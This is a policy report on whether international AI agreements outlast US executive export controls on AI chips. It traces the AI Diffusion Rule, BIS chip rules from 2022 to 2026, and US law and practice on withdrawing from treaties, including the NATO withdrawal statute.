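# Are international AI agreements harder to reverse than executive export controls, and what makes either last across governments?

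## What is being compared, and what counts as a reversal?

Governments limit the spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) across borders in two main ways. One country can restrict what companies export, as the United States does with the chips that train and run large AI systems, or several countries can sign an agreement on limits. Many people who want AI governance to last prefer agreements because they expect them to survive elections better. They argue that the next administration can withdraw an export rule, whereas a promise to other governments binds later administrations. The claim tested here is that a signed multilateral AI commitment is harder for a new government to undo than an executive export control.

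That is plausible, but too vague to test as stated, because the answer depends a good deal on what "signed commitment" and "undo" mean. A "signed commitment" can be a summit communiqué or a treaty with a permanent staff. "Undo" can mean that a government formally repeals a measure or that officials stop applying it.

### How US controls on AI chips work

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad. The American controls on AI hardware centre on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for large AI models. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the reasoning of people who favour tight control. They argue that computing power is a strategic asset if AI soon speeds up science, weapons design and cyber operations. American firms design and own more high-end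 GPUs than firms from any other country, and China cannot yet make enough of its own, so they think Washington can keep a lead by deciding who gets the chips. Some also argue on safety grounds that a race between countries becomes harder to slow as more of them reach the frontier.

Opponents respond that controls cause American firms to lose customers and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. They point to commercial satellites, where US controls may have helped rival industries grow. Winter-Levy found sympathy for both positions in the coalition around the incoming Trump administration. Because the policy is contested, a new government might well want to change it, which is why durability is worth examining.

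The legal basis for executive export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress delegated part of that power to the executive through the Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), the President "shall control" exports for listed purposes, and the Secretary of Commerce must keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules for civilian goods and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Besides shipments out of the United States, the controls cover shipments from one foreign country to another, changes of user within a foreign country, and the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States.

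A company that needs a licence applies to BIS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021), Commerce must take a first step within nine days, such as granting the application, announcing a denial or referring the case to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial; silence counts as no objection. Disagreements go up through three committees and can reach the President. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

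Unlike the export statutes before it, the 2018 Act has no expiry date. But Congress left the executive to decide which items need a licence, and the Act's general grant of power does not require a President to keep any particular chip on the list.

Congress also exempted export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that makes agencies invite public comment and lets people challenge rules in court. The President must notify one committee in each house before amending the regulations but does not need either committee's approval. This makes export rules unusually easy to issue and to withdraw. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced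 chips in data centres that sell significant remote computing to Chinese companies, among others. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The domestic ladder

An agency rule is one rung on a ladder of domestic instruments. Higher up, more people have to agree before the instrument exists.

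| Domestic instrument | Who must agree to create it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | The agency, or the President | The same officials or their successors, at any time |
| Guidance | The agency | The agency |
| Executive order | The President | Any later President, or Congress by statute |
| Agency rule | The agency, after consulting other departments | The agency, by a new rule, or Congress by statute |
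| Statute | Both houses and the President, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress, by a new statute |

Non-enforcement ranks lowest because the Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to impose civil penalties but does not require it. Guidance tells exporters how BIS interprets its own rules. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the guidance BIS issued in spring 2025 as largely a restatement of existing policy. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, which ranks between guidance and a published rule.

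A measure's rung on the ladder shows who has the power to end it, but doesn't show whether they will want to. Executive orders, for example, can have very different lifespans. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI was repealed by the next administration. The procedure for reviewing export licences comes from a 1995 executive order, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as current practice in 2021, although any President in between could have revoked it with a signature.

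### The international ladder

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but in American usage the word usually means one that the Senate has approved. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) distinguishes the American forms of international agreement. All of them need at least one foreign partner to agree.

| International instrument | Who must agree to create it, on the US side | Who can end US participation |
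|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The President or an agency | The President |
| Sole executive agreement | The President, using powers the Constitution gives the office | The President |
| Executive agreement under an existing treaty | The President, using authority in a treaty the Senate approved | The President, unless the treaty or the Senate's conditions limit this |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The President and both houses of Congress | Presidents claim the power unless the statute limits it; some scholars disagree |
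| Article II treaty | The President and two-thirds of the senators present | The President alone, in modern practice |
| Treaty-based organisation | Depends on how the country joins; for the World Health Organization, Congress passed a law | One member can leave, but cannot close the organisation for the others |

A political commitment is a signed or announced undertaking that is not binding under international law. Well-known examples in Brookings' *Use and abuse of non-binding international agreements* include the Iran nuclear deal, the OECD/G20 agreement on global tax reform and parts of the Paris Agreement on climate change. Most AI declarations that governments have signed are also political commitments.

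Nonbinding agreements are common. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built two databases holding more than three thousand made by US officials. These agreements appeal to presidents because they need no vote in Congress and, in the executive branch's own view, can cover almost any subject. Until September 2023, the executive branch also had no general duty to report them to Congress. It now does, but GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the State Department was late with nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments it reported between October 2023 and March 2025.

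Article II treaties, by contrast, have become less common. Bradley and colleagues report that President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 a year, George W. Bush 12 and Obama five, while Trump sent five in total over his first three and a half years. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." The international alternative to AI export controls is therefore more likely to be a political commitment than a binding treaty.

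Only Congress can repeal a statute, but since the twentieth century Presidents have regularly taken the country out of treaties without asking the Senate that approved them. The Constitution has no provision on treaty withdrawal, and the Supreme Court has never settled who has the power to do it. Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, describes a long-standing debate between Congress and the executive over the proper procedure. The Justice Department took the President's side on congressional-executive agreements in 2018, when it concluded that Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement without Congress's approval. Critics replied that this would usurp Congress's power over foreign commerce. No court ruled on the dispute, because a new trade agreement replaced the old one. Congress can also force a withdrawal, as it did in 1986 when it overrode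 President Reagan's veto and ordered the end of an air services agreement with South Africa.

International agreements and export controls can also overlap. Many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. For export controls, such a law already exists, since one purpose of the 2018 Act is to carry out international commitments. BIS could therefore implement a future agreement to restrict AI chips through an ordinary rule, which a later administration could withdraw while the agreement itself stayed in force.

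### Four ways to undo a commitment

Formal repeal or withdrawal is the easiest reversal to see because it leaves a dated document, such as an agency's notice rescinding its rule or a government's notice to its partners that it is leaving. Even then, the announcement and the exit are separate events. In 2020 the first Trump administration gave one year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, but the Biden administration rescinded the notice before it took effect.

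A government can also announce that it will not enforce a rule that is still legally in force, which leaves exporters little reason to comply. Announcements can also come before the legal steps to remove a rule. In spring 2025, the Trump administration declared that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule before it had published any formal rescission. That rule, from January 2025, set out worldwide, tiered licensing of advanced AI chips and some model weights.

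Breach means violating a commitment while still bound by it. It can happen without anyone deciding to leave. If Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, because the later of the two prevails in domestic law. The treaty still binds the United States internationally, and its partners may have a legal claim. Strictly speaking, a government cannot breach a political commitment in this sense. If it breaks its word, others may resent that, but the international rules on responsibility for breach do not apply.

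The hardest form of reversal to detect is hollowing out, where a commitment remains formally in force but the government stops applying, funding or updating it. BIS could keep every chip rule in place and approve nearly every licence. It could also leave a technical threshold unchanged as the chips it was meant to catch change. Similarly, a country could remain in an international body but stop paying its dues or sending experts. Counting only repeals and withdrawals would miss these cases and make commitments on both ladders look more durable than they are.

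For that reason, this report calls a commitment durable if it continues to operate, rather than just remaining on paper, after a government that did not create it takes office. Age alone does not show this, because a ten-year-old rule may never have been in force under an unsympathetic government. The November 2026 chip rule has not yet been tested this way, since the administration that made it is still in power.

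By the same measure, some executive action has lasted very well. When the old export statute lapsed in 1994, President Clinton kept the controls running under emergency powers. Apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, when Congress briefly revived the statute, the system ran under those powers until 2018, through three changes of party in the White House. George W. Bush renewed it with a new order in August 2001. The system lasted even though the contents of the control list changed a great deal. For nearly a quarter of a century, it rested on a legal basis that any of those Presidents could have ended, though presumably none of them wanted to.

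### "International" is not the same as "binding"

People who defend the claim that international agreements are harder to reverse usually compare a BIS rule with a treaty. The two differ in more than one way, because the treaty involves other governments and is also legally binding with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If treaties turned out to last longer, it would be impossible to tell from this comparison whether the foreign partners or the Senate vote was the reason.

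A fairer test compares domestic and international instruments that need the same approval. A BIS rule and a political commitment both come from the executive alone, and a new President can end either without a vote. A statute and a congressional-executive agreement both need a majority in each house. The statute is, if anything, harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it, while Presidents claim they can usually leave the agreement by themselves. On American legal rules alone, neither pair supports the claim that international agreements are harder to reverse.

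If the international form does make a commitment last longer, most of that effect has to come from outside domestic law, from how other governments respond when a country abandons the commitment and how its own voters and companies react. Bradley and colleagues note that international law often relies on coordination, reciprocity and reputation for enforcement, and that non-binding agreements therefore often work much as binding ones do. So a political commitment could be harder to drop than a treaty whose other parties are indifferent.

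## How quickly have US AI chip controls been made and unmade?

Four years of US rules on AI chips give a fair test of an assumption behind the case for preferring international agreements, which is that a new government can easily undo an executive export control. BIS has often changed its rules within weeks, and in May 2025 it disabled a major one with a press release. But only one of the large reversals clearly resulted from an election, and the central restriction on selling the most advanced chips to China has so far outlasted the administration that created it.

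| Change | Legal instrument | Speed | Did a change of government cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls on AI chips for China, October 2022 | Notice to Nvidia in August, then a published BIS rule | More than six months from the President's approval to publication | No |
| Tighter limits, October 2023 | Interim final rule | About a month from announcement to effect | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule | In force at once, compliance due four months later | No, but officials hurried to finish before the handover |
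| Refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Press release | Immediate | Yes |
| Ban on H20 sales to China, April 2025, reversed in August | Licence requirement, then a deal with the chipmakers | About four months from ban to reversal | No |
| Controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies, September 2025, suspended in November | Interim final rule, then a final rule suspending it | About six weeks from rule to suspension | No |
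| Permission to seek licences for H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Presidential announcement, then a final rule in January 2026 | About five weeks | Partly |
| Limits on remote access and repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule, November 2026 | Interim final rule | Three days from filing to effect | Not the new limits; the repeal completed the decision of May 2025 |

### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

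According to The Wire China, a business magazine, President Biden's staff spent most of his first two years preparing the first rule, and he had approved the controls by early 2022. American officials hoped that Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, would join, but the talks went slowly. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and H100. The rule published on 7 October covered high-performance chips and chipmaking equipment. It set a "presumption of denial" for China, meaning that officials refuse licence applications by default. By the end of January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to follow.

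Nvidia responded with two modified chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. BIS banned those a year later through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the China-wide licence requirements of 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. BIS also extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China, a provision that later caused problems.

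Changes like these are weak evidence that the controls are fragile. Chips improve and sellers design around thresholds, so a control soon stops working if nobody updates it. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials had to keep updating the limits as their information changed.

The AI Diffusion Rule extended chip controls to the whole world. Earlier controls had concentrated on China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, embargoed countries remained shut out, and most countries fell in between. In this middle group, a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without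 a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or double that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies that gained trusted status could exceed these caps, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can use them to run the system. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the controls applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

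### Disowned within four months, repealed after twenty-two

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. It took effect immediately, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some provisions. This delay made the rule easy to abandon, because companies did not yet have to obey it. Nvidia had publicly condemned the rule, and India and Israel had complained about being left out of the favoured group.

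On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department described the rescission as "announced" in one version of its press release and "initiated" in the other. It had not repealed the rule, and it later confirmed that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new rulemaking.

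Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, whether the press release was a rule. A year after the release, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the department had suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone instead of setting priorities among cases. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so on GAO's reading Commerce had skipped a required step. But GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had neither submitted the press release nor indicated whether it would.

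The rule was still law, and the government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 Act. An exporter could fairly argue that it had relied on the press release, but it couldn't be sure that a future enforcement official would accept the argument. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule and to weigh the risk of any violation.

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said in a spring 2026 interview for Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that he thought existing shipments were broadly normal. But a company choosing a country for a data centre could not tell whether Washington would restrict exports to it a month or a year later, so some companies held back investment while others rushed to build before the policy changed again.

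BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also weakened an older control that BIS says it never meant to suspend. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even when the buyer was in a third country. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

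BIS did not answer clearly until 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement had remained in force throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It had hinted at this in January by publishing a rule that kept a presumption of denial for these buyers. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* nonetheless describes the episode as an opening that Commerce created, and reports that it is unclear how many chips went through it. BIS did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The reversal of one rule therefore put part of an older rule in doubt for a year, although both administrations wanted to keep the older rule.

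The administration had trouble producing a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported that BIS sent a new rule to the White House's regulatory review office in February 2026. In March the administration withdrew a planned replacement. BIS did not formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, a little over eighteen months after disavowing it.

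The repeal removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), also lists the country caps and the special authorisations for data centres as removed. But Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the "foreign direct product rule" for advanced chips, which extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

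BIS also brought back some of the Diffusion Rule's logic. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington controlled only known smuggling hotspots, smugglers would move elsewhere and officials would have to keep adding countries. In November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. It exempted sales to qualifying American-headquartered companies in those countries if the exporter reports the sales.

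The Diffusion Rule was repealed 22 months after it was published, but BIS never enforced its new worldwide licence requirements.

### Why BIS can act within days

Legal procedure does not explain the eighteen-month delay in repealing the Diffusion Rule, because BIS can skip much of the Administrative Procedure Act. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on the day it was published. BIS cited section 1762 of the 2018 Act as exempting it from publishing a proposed rule, inviting comments and delaying the effective date. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the same Act for a rule in November 2026, though the agency is accepting comments on that rule until 19 January 2027.

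Section 1762 also shields export rules from most challenges in court. Companies can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but they cannot argue that a rule is arbitrary or that the agency failed to explain it, which is how opponents often delay or overturn other regulations. A lawsuit therefore has little chance of blocking a new control or preventing the repeal of an old one.

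Congress can pass a resolution rejecting a new rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the President can veto it, so this is a weak check on a rule the President wants. In practice, the main checks are inside the executive branch, where departments disagree and the White House reviews drafts. The failed replacement of March 2026 suggests that these checks can be strong.

A president can revoke an executive order even faster. President Biden signed a broad order on AI on 30 October 2023, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. His administration took almost four months to disown the Diffusion Rule and 22 months to repeal it. The order was probably quicker to undo partly because it mainly gave instructions to officials, who could simply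 stop following them. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of a detailed licensing system that companies used every day, so repealing it meant deciding what would replace those parts.

### Reversals without an election

Several of the quickest reversals came from an administration undoing its own policy. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits and sold it legally to China under Biden. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence, which amounted to a ban. By August the administration had reversed that ban, along with one on AMD's MI308 chip, in exchange for 15 percent of the sales. This returned H20 policy roughly to where Biden had left it, apart from the new charge. The administration published no regulation for either step. The Wire China reported that export controls had become leverage in trade talks with China.

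On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later it published a suspension of that rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The decision on Nvidia's H200 is harder to classify because it loosened controls but attached demanding conditions. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license sales of this more powerful chip to China, and BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. For chips up to roughly the H200's level, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller must certify that American orders will not suffer. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent,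 the Trump administration may be right* (2026) adds that the US government takes 25 percent of the sale price.

An election probably explains part of this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", so a Democratic administration would probably not have made it. But Trump had been President for almost eleven months by then and had left the presumption of denial in place. The election brought in a president willing to trade chip access for other things, and the timing then depended on the bargaining. The rule changed quickly, but according to Brookings, no H200s had shipped by late February 2026 because American security reviews were continuing and China had not settled its own import rules.

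The November 2026 rule tightened controls under the same President. For years BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally use American chips in a Malaysian data centre, even though it could not have bought the same chips and shipped them home.

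Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. This performance metric combines a chip's speed with the numerical precision of its calculations. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

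The immediate cause of the rule was a scandal involving Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The Treasury Secretary had also criticised Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS issued the rule as Trump was leaving for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so the administration was willing to tighten controls even with trade talks approaching.

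### What survived the change of President

Two interim final rules that BIS published one day apart show that a control's legal form did little to determine whether it lasted. BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and a rule on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, on 16 January. The foundry rule followed news that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, may have inadvertently made chips for Huawei, a Chinese company on the US blacklist. It required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless, for example, BIS had approved the designer.

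The Trump administration inherited both rules in the same week and could have dropped either with a press release, but it kept the foundry rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was still administering that rule in April 2026, and in November it narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption.

The most likely explanation is that the rules hurt different groups. The foundry rule mainly made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through middlemen. The Diffusion Rule also limited sales to friendly countries, so it angered both American companies and foreign partners. Restricting China had support in both parties before Biden's first rule. Trump's first administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and used the foreign direct product rule against it in 2020. Republicans in Congress welcomed the October 2022 controls and asked for more.

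The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it still banned sales of the most advanced ones, including newer Nvidia chips well ahead of the H100 and H200. But it now considers applications to sell the H200, which it would have refused in 2022, when officials were anxious to keep even the less capable H100 from Chinese companies. The policy has held if its aim is to deny China the best chips currently on sale. But Sullivan's stated aim in September 2022 was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and by that standard the H200 decision was a substantial retreat.

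The written rules also don't fully show how strict the controls were in practice. In 2025 The Wire China reported that licence approvals had nearly stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting, while specialist staff left the government. Because an unprocessed application blocks a sale as effectively as a refusal, the controls may for a time have been tighter than the administration's public statements suggested.

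Executive controls are therefore easy to reverse in law, but they have proved only partly fragile in practice. BIS can withdraw any of these rules almost at once, but a new President withdrew the one that had drawn opposition at home and abroad and kept the ones his own party wanted. This evidence is limited, because only one change of President has happened since October 2022, and the new President had started the policy himself in his first term. Nobody yet knows how the controls would fare under a President who opposed restricting China's access to chips, which is one reason some members of Congress want to write the controls into law.

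## What must a government do to leave an international agreement?

A government that wants to leave a binding international agreement usually has to notify its partners in writing and then wait, often for six months or a year, while its obligations continue. By contrast, the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release that took effect the same day. In the United States, the waiting period is often the only real legal obstacle to leaving an agreement, because Presidents normally send the notice without asking Congress.

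### What international law requires

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a country may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Most modern agreements therefore include a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give.

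Under Article 56, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The party must then give at least 12 months' notice. Leaving out the exit clause can make a treaty harder to leave, but it can also lead to disputes about what the negotiators intended.

Under Article 62, a government can also argue for leaving because circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined. This argument succeeds only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Other parties normally get at least three months to object. The argument would probably be weak for an AI agreement, since anyone who signs one expects the technology to change.

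The procedure for leaving is simple. The government sends the other parties a written notice. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties cannot demand further proof of authority. Mulligan points out that a President's notice can therefore be valid internationally even if the President ignored a domestic requirement to consult Congress. The government normally has to leave the whole treaty rather than drop a single provision. Once the exit takes effect, the government's future obligations under the treaty end, but it remains answerable for what it did as a member.

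Notice periods vary a good deal. The table includes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles. It also includes the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

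| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" threaten the country's supreme interests |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Six months | Give the other party a similar explanation |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Six months | All parties hold a conference during the notice period |
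| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | One year | None now |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No notice in the first three years after the agreement took effect |
| Treaty with no withdrawal clause | At least 12 months | A right to leave must exist in the first place |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015), a political commitment | None | None |

None of these clauses lets the remaining members block a withdrawal. A country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give its reasons, but it decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Canada and Hungary, which keep the treaty's official records, must convene a meeting of the members 30 to 60 days after they receive the notice, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*. A political commitment requires no notice, and Mulligan adds that this is true even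 if the text contains a withdrawal clause.

A withdrawal clause mainly delays a government's exit. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a government can revoke its notice before it takes effect, which allowed President Biden to cancel the first American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO). If a President gave notice at a random moment in a four-year term, a one-year notice period would run past the next inauguration about one time in four, and a six-month period about one time in eight. A President determined to leave can avoid the risk that a successor revokes the notice by giving it early in the term.

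### How American Presidents came to leave treaties alone

Congress once had a much larger part in ending treaties. Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) starts the history in 1798, when Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For most of the 19th century, Congress or the Senate directed or authorised the President to give notice, or approved the notice afterwards. The McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own in 1899, but a government memorandum of 1909 still described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral exits increased under Franklin Roosevelt and eventually became normal.

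The Supreme Court has considered only one challenge to the practice, *Goldwater v. Carter*. President Carter had decided to end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of opening relations with Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other members of Congress sued. A district judge agreed that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of Congress. The appeals court reversed that decision, partly because the treaty's termination clause did not restrict who could use it.

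In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the President and Congress to settle. Justice Powell voted to dismiss because Congress had not formally opposed the President, but wrote that if it had, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only Justice Brennan decided the constitutional question. He sided with Carter on the narrow ground that Presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise.

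Judges later dismissed a suit over a treaty with Nicaragua and another, by 32 members of the House, over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The President's power to leave alone therefore rests on repeated practice and on the courts' reluctance to interfere. That practice may be weaker than it looks. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of lawyers and congressional staff, describes research on a State Department list of unilateral exits that the government often cites. According to that research, most of the listed exits were from old naturalisation treaties that court rulings had made unenforceable, and officials ended them in consultation with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

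### Can Congress forbid a President to leave?

According to the Congressional Research Service, most specialists in this area of law think a President may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and Congress has not prohibited it. The Justice Department rejected the idea that Congress can impose such a limit in its *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), which described the President's authority as exclusive. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch had publicly made that claim.

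In 2019 Congress required the President to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration ignored the requirement in 2020, and the department defended that decision afterward. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

Defenders of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official. The Senate has to confirm many senior appointees, but the President can generally fire them without its consent. They add that a country needs to speak to foreign governments with one voice. Their opponents compare treaties to statutes, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land, and no President can repeal a statute alone. The defenders reply that the two differ because Congress can pass a statute over a veto but cannot make a President ratify a treaty.

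Some scholars want the legislature to have the same role in leaving an agreement as it had in joining. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* would require Congress's input even for leaving the Paris Agreement, on which Congress never held an up-or-down vote, and calls for Congress to take part in leaving the non-binding Iran deal. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) argues only that the President should not have exclusive authority in every case. This narrower position seems easier to defend, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate foreign commerce and fund the armed forces, and many treaties concern one or the other.

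Congress took its strongest position on treaty withdrawal in December 2023. A section of that year's defence act forbids the President to suspend or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. The section also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the President to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days in advance. No other statute has ever forbidden a President to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. According to Al-Monitor's *Can Trump pull US out of NATO* (2026), the section's lead sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now Trump's Secretary of State.

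A lawsuit under this statute would start from a better position than Goldwater's did. Congress has now taken the formal action that Justice Powell found missing. Courts also give a President the least latitude when he defies a statute, so he would have to show that the Constitution gives him a power Congress cannot limit. When the statute became law, the Biden administration chose not to question its constitutionality, which would make a later claim of exclusive power look like a change of position.

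Finding someone who can sue is the harder problem. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own, and individual legislators usually fail that test when they complain that a President has bypassed Congress. An early version of the NATO provision would have let either chamber authorise a lawsuit, but negotiators dropped that part to save the rest. Participants in the Brookings meeting suggested other plaintiffs: Americans who work directly for NATO (perhaps fewer than 100 people), defence contractors, and the state of Virginia, where NATO has a command. They also thought the year between notice and exit might be the only time when a court would find the case neither premature nor too late.

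A former lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel expects that office to tell Trump he can ignore the 2023 statute (*Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*). So far he has not tried to withdraw. In April 2026 he said he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), but by October senior officials were denying any plan to leave. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House have nonetheless introduced another bill, which would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it and speed up court review. Presumably its sponsors doubt that the 2023 statute is enough.

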